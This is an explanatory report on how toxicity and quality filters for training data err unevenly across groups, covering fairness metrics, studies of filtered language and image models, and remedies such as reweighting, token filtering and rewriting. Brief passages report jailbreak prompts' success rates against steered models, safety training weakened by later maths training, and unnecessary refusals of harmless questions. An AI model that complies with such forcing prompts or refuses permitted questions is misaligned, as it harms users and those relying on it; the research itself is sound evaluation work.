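A developer could use a higher threshold for text about one group than for other text. The clearest reason to do so is that the classifier gives text about that group scores that are too high. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes an example from criminal justice. COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US courts use, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In data from Broward County, Florida, women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a judge who treated men and women with the same score alike would hold women to a stricter standard.

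The same reasoning applies to sentences containing "gay" if a classifier scores them too high. Suppose a score of 0.6 for these sentences means the same probability of harm as a score of 0.3 for other text. Setting the thresholds at 0.6 and 0.3 respectively would then apply the same standard to both.

Using separate thresholds is more controversial when the scores are already accurate and the only aim is to make the error rates equal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with two groups, in which a given score means the same probability for both. In this report's terms, 50% of the items about one group are harmful, compared with 30% of those about the other. The last precision figure in the table follows from the other numbers.

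| | 50% harmful, threshold 0.5 | 30% harmful, threshold 0.5 | 30% harmful, threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 26.7% | 9.3% | 26.9% |
| Recall | 71.8% | 47.4% | 73.4% |
| Precision | 73% | 69% | 54% |

With a shared threshold, the false positive rate is nearly three times as high for the first group, even though the scores are accurate for both. The rates differ because more of the items about the first group, including harmless ones, have features that make harm likely. Lowering the threshold for the second group makes the false positive rates almost equal, but only by removing far more harmless items about that group, while just as many harmless items about the first group are still removed.

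The developer could instead raise the first group's threshold, which would keep more harmless material about the group but also more of the abuse aimed at it. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that if scores are accurate and errors do equal harm to everyone, using the same threshold for all groups is best for each of them, and forcing error rates to match can hurt both groups. Their argument is weaker for training-data filters, because many of the scores are plainly inaccurate.

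An error may also do more harm for some groups than for others, which Corbett-Davies and Goel accept could justify separate thresholds. Losing one harmless page about football makes little difference to a dataset with millions of them. Losing one of the few pages in a minority dialect matters more, particularly if other filters have already caused exclusion amplification. If keeping a harmful document does 9 units of harm and removing a harmless one does 1, the threshold is 0.1. If removing a harmless document about a rarely mentioned group does 3 units of harm, the threshold for that group rises to 0.25.

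However, scarcity can also increase the harm from keeping a hateful document. If a dataset contains only a few hundred documents about a group, each hateful one makes up a larger share of what a model learns about that group. If both harms tripled, the threshold would stay at 0.1, so scarcity alone doesn't determine whether a filter should be more lenient.

Separate thresholds are also hard to apply, because the filter has to work out which group a text concerns, and a page may mention several groups or attack one without naming it. For dialect, the filter would have to guess from vocabulary, which is unreliable. A separate threshold also cannot help if the classifier gives harmless and hateful sentences about a group similar scores. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* suggests that the thresholds it used may have caused Perspective's many false positives on text about gay people. A higher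 threshold would solve the problem only if most of the hateful samples scored higher than most of the wrongly flagged ones, and the study does not report whether they did.

Developers can also leave the threshold alone and try to make up for the losses by reweighting what remains.

### When measures of fairness conflict

Disputes about COMPAS led to two mathematical results that people sometimes cite as proof that a fair classifier is impossible. In 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. Its developer replied that the tool's precision was the same for both groups.

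Both claims were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why. If *p* is the share of a group's items that are harmful, the definitions of the measures imply that

false positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × recall

If *p*, the share of cases that are truly positive, differs between two groups, a classifier with the same precision and recall for both must have different false positive rates, unless it never wrongly flags anything. In Chouldechova's data on reoffending, *p* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

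In the example above, 10% of the documents in group A and 1% of those in group B are hateful. If the filter has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2% for both groups, the formula gives a precision of 82% for group A and 29% for group B. To raise its precision for group B to 82% at the same recall, the filter would need a false positive rate of 0.18% for that group, one-eleventh of the rate for group A.

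Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result about the scores themselves. They consider three conditions:

- A given score means the same probability of harm for both groups, and that probability equals the score.
- Harmless items have the same average score in both groups.
- Harmful items have the same average score in both groups.

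A classifier can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups have the same share of harmful items. It can come close to meeting them only if one of those two exceptions is close to true.

Either exception will rarely apply to filters, because people attack some groups much more than others. An auditor who checks enough measures will therefore find one on which a filter treats groups unequally. For an audit to be very informative, the auditor has to say which measure matters and why.

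But the results still allow a developer to equalise false positive rates, recall, or both. Chouldechova suggests that giving up equal precision may sometimes be the best choice, and that separate thresholds are one way to do it. This loss seems smaller for a filter than for a court, because a judge needs "high risk" to mean the same thing for every defendant, while nobody reads a filter's decision on a single page before acting on it.

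The results also give little information about the size of the gaps. A better classifier can lower the false positive rate for every group at once, and the conflict disappears as its predictions approach perfection. The results are no excuse for a filter that flags "I am a gay man" as abuse, because better training data could correct that mistake. Corbett-Davies and Goel go further and argue that the results mainly show a conflict between flawed definitions of fairness rather than a basic limit on fair classification.

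### Mistakes and disagreements about harm

All these calculations assume that someone has correctly labelled each document as harmful or harmless. Chouldechova points out that even the COMPAS data lacks fully reliable labels, because it records who was caught reoffending rather than everyone who reoffended. According to FBI figures cited in the paper, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch reoffenders from one group more often than those from another, the error rates will be misleading.

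Better records could reveal the facts about crime, but for some text there is no fact about whether it is toxic. *Dolma* notes that toxicity has no single definition and that people define it differently depending on their task, social identity and beliefs.

The choice of definition can change a filter's measured error rates a lot, even when the filter removes exactly the same documents. Suppose people disagree about 400 of the 1,000 documents about group A that the earlier table counts as hateful, and the filter removes 320 of those 400. If an auditor counts all 400 as harmless, the false positive rate rises from 2% to 5.3%, and precision falls from 82% to 49%.

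Giving people more context is one way to tell a mistake from a disagreement. If they then agree, the original label or the classifier was probably wrong, as with some of the tweets in the study where Sap and colleagues pointed out the dialect to annotators. A better classifier could learn from the corrected labels, and could also learn that a description of a wart examination is medical advice.

More context does not always lead to agreement. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, where annotators often disagreed with the filters, an advertisement for sex workers could both demean them and make them visible. The cost rule does not cover this case because it assumes that a document is either harmful to keep or harmless, so keeping it and removing it cannot both be mistakes. Here, both do some harm. A developer has to decide which harm is worse, and a more accurate classifier could only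 apply that decision more consistently.

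## What the errors do to trained models

A filter's errors matter mainly because they affect the models trained on the data. Researchers can measure this effect directly by training two models on the same collection, one with the filter and one without. Training is expensive, so many studies instead compare existing models, or check whether a pattern in the data also appears in a model's behaviour. These methods make it harder to rule out other causes.

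### Language models trained on filtered text

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, DeepMind researchers compared models with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) trained on different versions of C4. They removed documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on Perspective, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, respectively.

Filtering did reduce toxic output. The researchers gave each model harmless openings of web texts and sampled 25 continuations per opening. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 44% without the extra filtering to 17% with the strictest filter.

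The filtered models were also worse at predicting text. The usual measure is the *loss*, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to each correct next token in a text. The strictest filter raised the loss by 0.90 on the most toxic C4 documents and by 0.17 on the least toxic. Overall, the model trained with it performed about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

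Filtering worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. Without the extra filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, it did worse on the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans. The original model had predicted this text better than text about European Americans, so the filter did more than worsen existing weaknesses.

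Filtering widened an existing gap between dialects by raising the model's loss more on African American English. The original model already had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African American English, compared with 4.77 on tweets in white-aligned English. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 0.4% and 0.8% for the correct next token.

Some of these increases may come from training on less data, since the strictest filter discarded 78% of the documents. Comparing the filtered model with one trained on a random 22% of C4 would show how much.

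A serious bias can also change the loss only slightly. The paper proves this for filters applied to a model's output. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the loss on a text of *n* tokens by at most −ln(ε) ÷ *n*. Suppose a filter rejects 99% of texts about women and accepts all other texts. The loss on a 100-token text about women would rise by at most 0.046, even though the system would hardly ever write about women.

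The classifier's errors also distort the evaluation. Perspective scored some of the most heavily filtered model's outputs above 0.5, and 30.2% of those contained the word "gay". When the researchers prompted this model with tweets, Perspective flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of the tweets in African American English and 14% of those in white-aligned English. Human raters judged 100 continuations for each dialect and found similarly low toxicity in both. A developer who tightened the filter until Perspective's scores reached zero would partly be teaching the model to avoid the word "gay".

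### Detoxifying a finished model

Developers can also try to make a model less toxic after its main training. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways of doing this on a medium-sized version of GPT-2. One method trained the model further on harmless comments. Two others steered the model as it generated text, one by adjusting its internal state and the other by combining its predictions with those of a second model. The fourth generated ten texts and kept the least toxic. These tests don't show what filtering the original training data would have done.

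Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. At a perplexity of 50, a model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Adjusting the model's internal state multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

The dialect test used tweets in African American English and equivalents in white-aligned English. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions. With the method that uses a second model, at its strongest setting, perplexity was almost 400 times as high.

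Crowdworkers also compared the corrected models' continuations of 100 tweets with those from the original GPT-2. All four correction methods made the model more likely to change the subject after a prompt in African American English.

Every method relied on human-labelled comments collected by Jigsaw, so Xu and colleagues blame the same biased labels that affect toxicity filters. They also mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

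Both studies are from 2021 and tested models that only continue a text. Developers now give assistants much more training after this stage, so the effects could be larger or smaller today.

### What image models lose outside the West

For image models, the best comparisons concern filters for language and quality. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained models similar to CLIP on three versions of a Google dataset: image-caption pairs with English captions only, pairs with captions in all languages, and the second set with its captions translated into English. They trained three models on each version, and each model processed 10 billion pairs.

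| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Objects from six world regions (GeoDE) | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks worldwide | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

The English-only models did best on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from a few Western countries, and worst on the other tests. One misidentified the Milad Tower in Iran as the CN Tower in Canada. Someone who checked only ImageNet would have concluded that the language filter was an improvement.

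The differences on household objects are small on average but larger for poor households. The English-only models recognised 29.9% of objects from homes with a monthly income of up to $200 and 62.4% from the richest homes, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. The gap was 27.4 points for models trained on translated captions from all languages.

Developers can recover some of the loss. A model trained on the translated data for five-sixths of the time and on English pairs for the rest matched the English-only models on ImageNet. It scored 45.9% on landmarks, about two points higher than the English-only models but well below the models trained only on translated data.

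Dropping every language except English is more drastic than CLIP filtering, which only reduces the other languages' share. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP filtering in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. From 100 billion image-text pairs, they made three training sets of 5 billion pairs each. For the first set, they selected English pairs with CLIP. For the second, they used another classifier that judges whether image and text match. The third was a sample of English pairs with no quality filter.

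The model trained on the CLIP-filtered set scored best on Western-oriented tests, but models trained on either filtered set did worse on tests of cultural diversity than the one trained on the unfiltered sample. The CLIP-filtered set and the unfiltered sample were both in English and the same size, so neither language nor size can explain the difference between them. This result is much stronger evidence against the filter than a low pass rate, because it shows that the missing material affected what the model could do.

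Wang and colleagues also trained models on random samples of 10 billion pairs and on the full 100 billion, giving every model the same amount of training. With the full set, their largest model's ImageNet accuracy rose only from 74.4% to 75.1%. When the model was shown ten household photographs from each place and had to guess where others came from, its accuracy rose from 40.9% to 46.3%. Rare material therefore seems worth keeping even when it hardly improves results on the usual tests.

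Training on more data did not reduce stereotypes. At every dataset size, the models labelled roughly 85% of randomly chosen ImageNet pictures "male" rather than "female", and their associations between gender and jobs such as "nurse" or "doctor" did not weaken.

Unlike OpenAI's work on DALL·E 2, neither study tested a filter for nudity or hate. Wang and colleagues used Google's SafeSearch to remove harmful images from all their data, so their comparison cannot show what harm that step did to the models.

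Gadre and colleagues tested their DataComp models on photographs of faces. The models trained on filtered data misclassified 20.7% of Black men, 19.3% of East Asian men and 17% of Southeast Asian men as women. The curators had blurred the faces in the training pictures, which may have contributed to these errors. Measuring the filter's effect would require comparing these rates with those of a model trained on the unfiltered pool.

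### Faces labelled "criminal"

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of how content that filters miss may affect image models. It compares publicly available CLIP models trained on LAION-400M with models of the same design trained on LAION-2B-en, which has a slightly higher rate of hateful captions.

They used portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone has a neutral expression and wears the same grey T-shirt. Each model had to choose between eight labels: "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". OpenAI had used all but "human being" in its own test of CLIP. The table shows how often the models chose "criminal" for men, with the result for the smaller training dataset first.

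| Men | ViT-B-16 (150 million parameters) | ViT-B-32 (151 million) | ViT-L-14 (428 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 89% → 49% | 99% → 80% | 12% → 77% |
| Latino | 84% → 38% | 98% → 51% | 2% → 71% |
| White | 63% → 27% | 89% → 33% | 8% → 61% |
| Asian | 42% → 10% | 89% → 10% | 0% → 29% |

For the largest model, the rate rose by 65 percentage points for Black men and 69 points for Latino men. The paper's abstract reports these as increases of "65% and 69%", which understates them, since the rate for Black men became about six times as high. For the two smaller models, the rates for men fell, as did most of the rates for women. Another chart in the paper shows somewhat different changes for these two models, but the rates for men also fall there.

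A larger dataset therefore did not consistently make models more likely to label men as criminals. An earlier version of the study, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), reported that the average "criminal" score for Black men rose from 0.22 to 0.65. The smaller models' results show how much such a finding depends on the model tested.

The differences between groups are more consistent. All six models in the table labelled Black men as criminals more often than they did white men. With the larger dataset, this gap widened from 10 to 46 percentage points for ViT-B-32 and from 4 to 16 points for ViT-L-14, but narrowed from 26 to 23 points for ViT-B-16.

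The choice of labels probably inflated all the rates. Few people would caption a portrait "a photo of a human being", and a plain photograph of someone with a neutral expression looks rather like a police mugshot. Both could lead a model to choose "criminal" for anyone, but they don't explain the racial gap, because people of all races were photographed in the same way. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels or wording could reverse the results.

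The models also scored the animal labels close to zero. The paper's text says the models chose these labels instead of "human being", but the scores it reports contradict this.

This comparison of trained models did not isolate the effect of the hateful captions. LAION-2B-en also has a looser CLIP threshold and several times as many pairs. Judging by the model file names, the models trained on it processed 32 to 34 billion pairs, compared with about 13 billion for the others. If hateful captions were the main cause, the rates should rise in all three designs. Testing this would require training one model on LAION-2B-en with the hateful captions removed and another with the same number of random captions removed.

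### How well the data predicts a model's bias

Girrbach and colleagues looked for a more general link between data and models. They took 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", that appeared at least 100 times in LAION-400M's captions. For each word, they calculated the share of pictures that showed only women, out of those that showed only women or only men.

They then measured whether CLIP models trained on LAION-400M associated each word more closely with pictures of women or of men. The dataset shares predicted 57% to 71% of the variation in these associations, depending on the test pictures. They also generated pictures for each word with two early versions of Stable Diffusion and counted how many showed women. The shares in LAION-400M predicted about 64% of the variation, even though these versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B.

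These percentages measure how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. They do not mean that the data caused 60–70% of the bias, or that balancing the data would remove that much. The researchers did not retrain any models on changed data. A causal link is still plausible, because CLIP learns by matching pictures with their captions.

The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who were not white.

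If ordinary associations are an important cause of the bias, a better hate filter would not remove most of it, because a caption such as "a sailor on deck" is harmless on its own. Filtering may also cause some of the bias. LAION used CLIP to choose its image-text pairs, and in CommonPool the CLIP filter kept captions with "technology" more often when they also mentioned men.

### The case for keeping toxic text

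The main argument against training a model on less abuse is that it needs examples of abuse to recognise it, and may be easier to correct if it can.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 without its word list filter, using five different Perspective toxicity thresholds to filter the data. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying it, even after further training on labelled examples. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a toxicity classifier built on the model's internal state had an F1 score of 0.78 when the model was trained on unfiltered data and 0.73 when it was trained on the most strictly filtered data.

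Filtering also made the models slightly worse at answering questions on unrelated subjects. Average performance was 2.7% lower at the strictest threshold, which kept 61% of the data. The researchers suggest that the smaller amount of data may be the reason. But a quality filter that kept only 46% raised average performance by 0.7%, so the amount of data is probably not the whole explanation.

Quality filtering also increased toxic output. This fits the finding that quality filters keep most of the sentences that harm filters flag. In C4 and another large dataset, more toxic documents tended to have higher quality scores. Books partly explain this, since they contain well-edited prose as well as swearing and sex.

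Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that toxic training data makes a model easier to correct later. They trained Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on C4 with different amounts of text from 4chan, up to 25%. They kept the amount of C4 text constant so that a reduction in clean data could not explain any harm, and they trained each version twice.

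Their explanation is that a model's representations of different concepts can overlap. A network can represent a concept such as toxicity as a direction in its internal state, and developers can steer the model by pushing that state away from the direction. Because a network has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. Pushing the state away from toxicity therefore also disturbs any unrelated concept whose direction overlaps with it.

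Li and colleagues measure a concept's overlap as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other concept's. In a very small model trained on artificial data, concepts with few examples overlapped more with others, and adding examples reduced the overlap. After Olmo-1B was trained with 25% 4chan text, simple classifiers detected toxicity from its internal state about one percentage point more accurately on average.

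The table compares models trained on C4 alone with models trained with 10% 4chan text. Perspective scores toxicity from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. The loss measures how much the correction damaged the model's general ability to predict text. Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

| Training text | Correction | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
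|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| With 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| With 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| C4 | Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| With 4chan | Preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

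Without correction, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic. After weak steering, it was less toxic than the other model, with almost the same loss. The preference training result may matter more in practice, because developers commonly use such methods.

The advantage is less clear when the steering is strong. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the C4 model led to about the same loss. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic than the C4 model on one set of prompts but slightly more toxic on the other.

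Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to force harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model trained on 4chan text and 46% against the other model. With only 200 prompts, this difference could be due to chance.

The benefit depends on someone steering the model. If a developer releases a model's parameters, other people can run it without steering, and the version trained on 4chan text would then be more toxic than the version trained without it. Adding more than 10% 4chan text made the steered model more toxic again. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment.

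It is uncertain whether these results apply to larger models, since the language models in these training comparisons had at most 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models might benefit less. For *N* concepts in *M* dimensions, the largest overlap between any two directions must be at least

√((*N* − *M*) ÷ ((*N* − 1) × *M*))

With 12 concepts, this minimum is 0.43 in four dimensions and 0.21 in eight. A larger model has more dimensions, so its toxicity direction might overlap less with others even without extra toxic text. But larger models may also learn more concepts, which would increase the overlap.

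If the argument holds, keeping a hateful document would do less harm than it seems to, so developers could also use looser thresholds and remove less harmless text. But they would then rely more on correction after training, which in Xu and colleagues' experiments did the most damage to models' handling of African American English and text about minorities. Li and colleagues used loss on general web text to measure the side effects of steering, and this measure would not reveal that kind of damage.

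## Remedies that have been tried

Researchers have tried giving more weight to the data that remains after filtering, detecting harmful material more accurately, and labelling or rewriting it instead of deleting it. Most of their tests measured only one of the two errors, and several did not involve hateful content.

### Reweighting the data for DALL·E 2

For its image generator DALL·E 2, OpenAI trained classifiers to remove sexual and violent images, starting with a few hundred examples for each category. People then labelled images that the current classifier flagged, to reduce false positives, and images similar to ones it tended to miss, to reduce false negatives. The final filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not break the company's content rules.

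OpenAI then trained two versions of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. The filtered version produced fewer explicit and violent images, as intended. But when asked for "a ceo", it showed almost only men. The unfiltered version also showed more men than women, but the imbalance was smaller.

The company suggested two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, so even an accurate filter would remove more pictures of women, or the classifiers may have been biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* later named the same two causes.

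To measure the effect, OpenAI counted words in the captions. Filtering reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%, so the ratio of "man" to "woman" rose by about 9% (0.94 ÷ 0.86 = 1.09). This change is small compared with the near disappearance of women from the "ceo" pictures. The generator may have exaggerated the imbalance, or the filter may have affected some kinds of pictures much more than others.

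OpenAI illustrates its remedy with a dataset in which half the pictures show dogs and half show cats. A filter removes 75% of the dog pictures and 50% of the cat pictures, so dogs make up a third of what remains. Counting each remaining dog picture twice during training restores the balance.

To find such weights automatically, the company trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. If the classifier gives a probability *p* that an image came from the unfiltered dataset, then

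weight = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

Dogs make up half of the unfiltered pictures and a third of the filtered ones, so *p* for a dog picture is 0.6 and the weight is 1.5. For a cat picture, *p* is 0.43 and the weight is 0.75. Each dog picture therefore counts twice as much as each cat picture.

This classifier has to be fairly crude. If it learned exactly which images the filter removes, it would give all the remaining images the same weight, and the imbalance would stay. OpenAI used a simple classifier based on a small CLIP model, which could recognise broad categories but not reproduce the filter.

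After reweighting, "woman" was 1% less frequent than in the unfiltered data and "man" 1% more, so the ratio of "man" to "woman" was only about 2% higher than before filtering. (OpenAI's post lists the two words in the opposite order at this point, but its earlier figures support this reading.) OpenAI also trained the filtered model further with the new weights and found that it behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples, though it gives no figures.

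OpenAI did not report whether reweighting changed how much explicit imagery the model produced. Reweighting could have increased the amount, because images that resemble the removed ones get the highest weights. An image with a *p* of 0.8 counts four times as much as one with a *p* of 0.5. The highly weighted images include harmless pictures of women at the beach, but also any explicit pictures that the filter missed.

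Reweighting also does not bring back the harmless pictures that the filter removed. It makes the remaining ones count for more, so the model still learns from a narrower range of pictures of women. It aims only to restore the balance of the unfiltered data, which already led the model to show mostly male CEOs.

### Separating discussion of hatred from hatred

A more accurate filter could reduce both errors. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tried to build one that distinguishes pages that promote harm, which they call "toxic", from pages that discuss it, which they call "topical". A news report about a riot and a guide to sexual health are both topical. They apply these labels separately to five kinds of harm, including "hate and violence" and sexual content.

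They wrote detailed instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4o and tested it on 491 web pages that two experts had labelled.

| System | Kind of harm | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | All | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | All | 87% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | Hate and violence | 73% | 61% |

GPT-4o missed fewer harmful pages than Perspective, and a larger share of its flags were correct. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Perspective, which was not designed to detect things like drug sales. On a separate set of 1,680 texts, GPT-4o again had higher recall (91% against 55%) but lower precision (72% against 82%), so there it caught more harmful text partly by flagging more text overall, including more harmless text.

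Running GPT-4o on billions of pages would be expensive, so Mendu and colleagues used its labels for 253,000 pages to train a much smaller model, HarmFormer. HarmFormer had a precision of 92% and a recall of 88% for sexual content, but only 59% and 44% for hate and violence. About four in ten of its flags for hate and violence were therefore wrong, and it missed more than half of the hateful or violent pages.

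Most of HarmFormer's false positives were pages that reported harmful statements or events without endorsing them, the kind of page the topical label was supposed to protect. GPT-4o also supplied the labels for this test, so the test cannot reveal mistakes that HarmFormer shares with GPT-4o.

Mendu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to label three million pages from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, another filtered web dataset. The results suggest that telling the two kinds of page apart matters a great deal.

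| Dataset | Toxic, hate and violence | Topical, hate and violence | Toxic, sexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| C4 | 0.3% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 3.5% | 0.9% |

Filtering out every page about hate or violence from C4 would remove about nine pages that discuss the subject for each one that promotes it. C4 has a much lower share of toxic sexual pages than Common Crawl, but not a lower share of pages promoting hate or violence. This may be because C4's word list is mostly sexual terms, although the datasets also differ in age and in their other filters.

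The study covers only English and does not report errors by group or dialect. A filter could therefore do well on these tests and still wrongly flag pages about gay people more often than other pages.

For images, better detection may require a filter that analyses the picture and its caption together. Suppose the caption "Pest control needed here" accompanies a photograph of a mosque. A toxicity classifier would probably pass the caption, and a nudity classifier would pass the picture. A joint filter could detect the insult. It could also keep a museum's photograph of a Nazi poster because the caption explains what it is.

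A model that accepts both pictures and text could do this in principle. Qu and colleagues tested GPT-4V on pictures without captions, so their results cannot show how well it would do this.

### Removing words instead of pages

C4's filter removed a whole page if it found one listed word. A more precise filter could remove only the offending words. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this idea on medical knowledge rather than hate. They tried to train models that knew biology but not medicine, as a safe substitute for removing dangerous knowledge.

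One study compared removing whole documents with two ways of filtering single tokens. In the first, the model can read medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the second, a neutral marker replaces them.

Token filtering damaged the models' knowledge of biology less than document filtering did, for the same loss of medical knowledge. It also removed medical knowledge more thoroughly. Among the largest models (1.8 billion parameters), a model trained with the tokens replaced predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

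A similar filter could delete a slur from a news report and keep the rest. But hateful content is harder to isolate than medical content. Rathi and Radford point out that a model trained on filtered data will still have seen the words used in toxic text, only in other contexts. Some hateful sentences, such as "Those people have never understood hard work", also contain no single word that a filter could remove.

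Token filtering could also hide over-removal. If the classifier had learned to associate "gay" with abuse, it might delete that word from millions of harmless pages but keep the pages, so an audit that counted pages would miss the deletions.

Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can work well if the developer lowers its threshold and trains the model for long enough. With a lower threshold, a filter for medical text also removes some text about biology, and a filter for hate could remove more harmless text about the groups that people attack.

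### Labelling harmful text

Another approach is to keep harmful text in the training data but mark it as harmful. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used Detoxify to score the toxicity of every sentence in 1.95 million documents. They put a "good" marker before sentences with low scores and a "bad" marker before the rest. After training, they started each text with the "good" marker so that the model would continue with less toxic sentences.

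The model trained on text with markers produced output with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same text without them. Removing the most toxic documents also worked well, but less well than adding markers. The model trained with markers did about as well as the ordinary one on tests of language ability, while filtering lowered accuracy on some of the tests. The models were very small, with 124 million parameters.

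Detoxify's scores were used both to assign the markers and to evaluate the output, so the result shows mainly that the model learned to write text that Detoxify gives low scores. Korbak and colleagues used a version trained on data meant to reduce bias against identity terms. If that version still scored harmless sentences about gay people too high, the model would learn to treat such sentences as "bad" and would rarely write them after a "good" marker, even though the training data still contained them all. The study did not test for this.

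### Rewriting harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, rewrote harmful passages instead of removing them. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a language model rewrite passages that scored 1 to 3, adding context and explaining the risks. They turned the worst passages (4 and 5) into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into moral lessons.

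They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this material. They then gave each model safety training, followed by training on maths problems, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training. Finally, they measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
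| Only the safest original text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons added | 20.0% |

Strict filtering alone made the models slightly less safe, perhaps because they had never learned how to respond to harmful material. This fits other evidence that some toxic training data can be useful. When Maini and colleagues also inserted warning markers in harmful text and steered the model away from continuations likely to contain a marker, the attack success rate fell to about 8%. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) examines how the timing of such methods during training affects their results.

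The requests covered many kinds of harm, so these results are only weak evidence about racism in particular. The study did not measure over-removal. Its closest test used 300 harmless questions on sensitive subjects. The models trained with these methods did not refuse more of these questions, although the paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in unnecessary refusals.

Rewriting can also lose information. In one of the paper's examples, the original page describes a postcard of the lynching of three Black men in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920, and explains that such postcards were popular souvenirs in the United States. The rewritten version opens with a child asking a parent about a picture of "people hanging from trees". The parent explains that lynchings were often connected to racism and "a lack of understanding".

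The published part of the rewrite leaves out the place, the date and the souvenir trade, and adds trees that are not in the original. The original was a factual record of racist violence, and a developer might have wanted to keep it unchanged. An audit would count the page as kept, even though much of the history is missing.

### Choosing sources by hand

Developers can also ask people to choose what goes into a dataset. The best-known attempt is ROOTS, the text collection used to train the language model BLOOM. BigScience, an international collaboration of researchers, built it in 2022 to cover 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Participants chose and documented the sources for about 62% of the text. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a dataset drawn from Common Crawl, and speakers of the languages helped set its filters.

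This approach lets people who know a language include good sources that an automatic filter would reject. Speakers can also notice when a filter treats an ordinary word in their language as obscene. But a list of chosen sources does not show how often either error occurs. To measure that, researchers would have to label samples of what the participants included and what they left out.

Choosing sources creates its own gaps. A newspaper archive is easier to find and document than thousands of personal websites, so a carefully chosen collection might contain little informal writing in a minority dialect. BigScience still needed web data for more than a third of its text.

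### Publishing scores and error rates

Publishing raw scores, as LAION did for nudity, lets auditors see what each threshold would remove. But it also means distributing harmful material, or links to it, so that users can decide what to remove.

Hong and colleagues want datasets to remain open to independent auditors, but with licences that restrict misuse and a way for people to have material taken down.

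Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers publish their word lists and report how often each list flags text about different groups. To separate bias from real abuse, developers would also have to publish false positive rates for samples that people had judged harmless.

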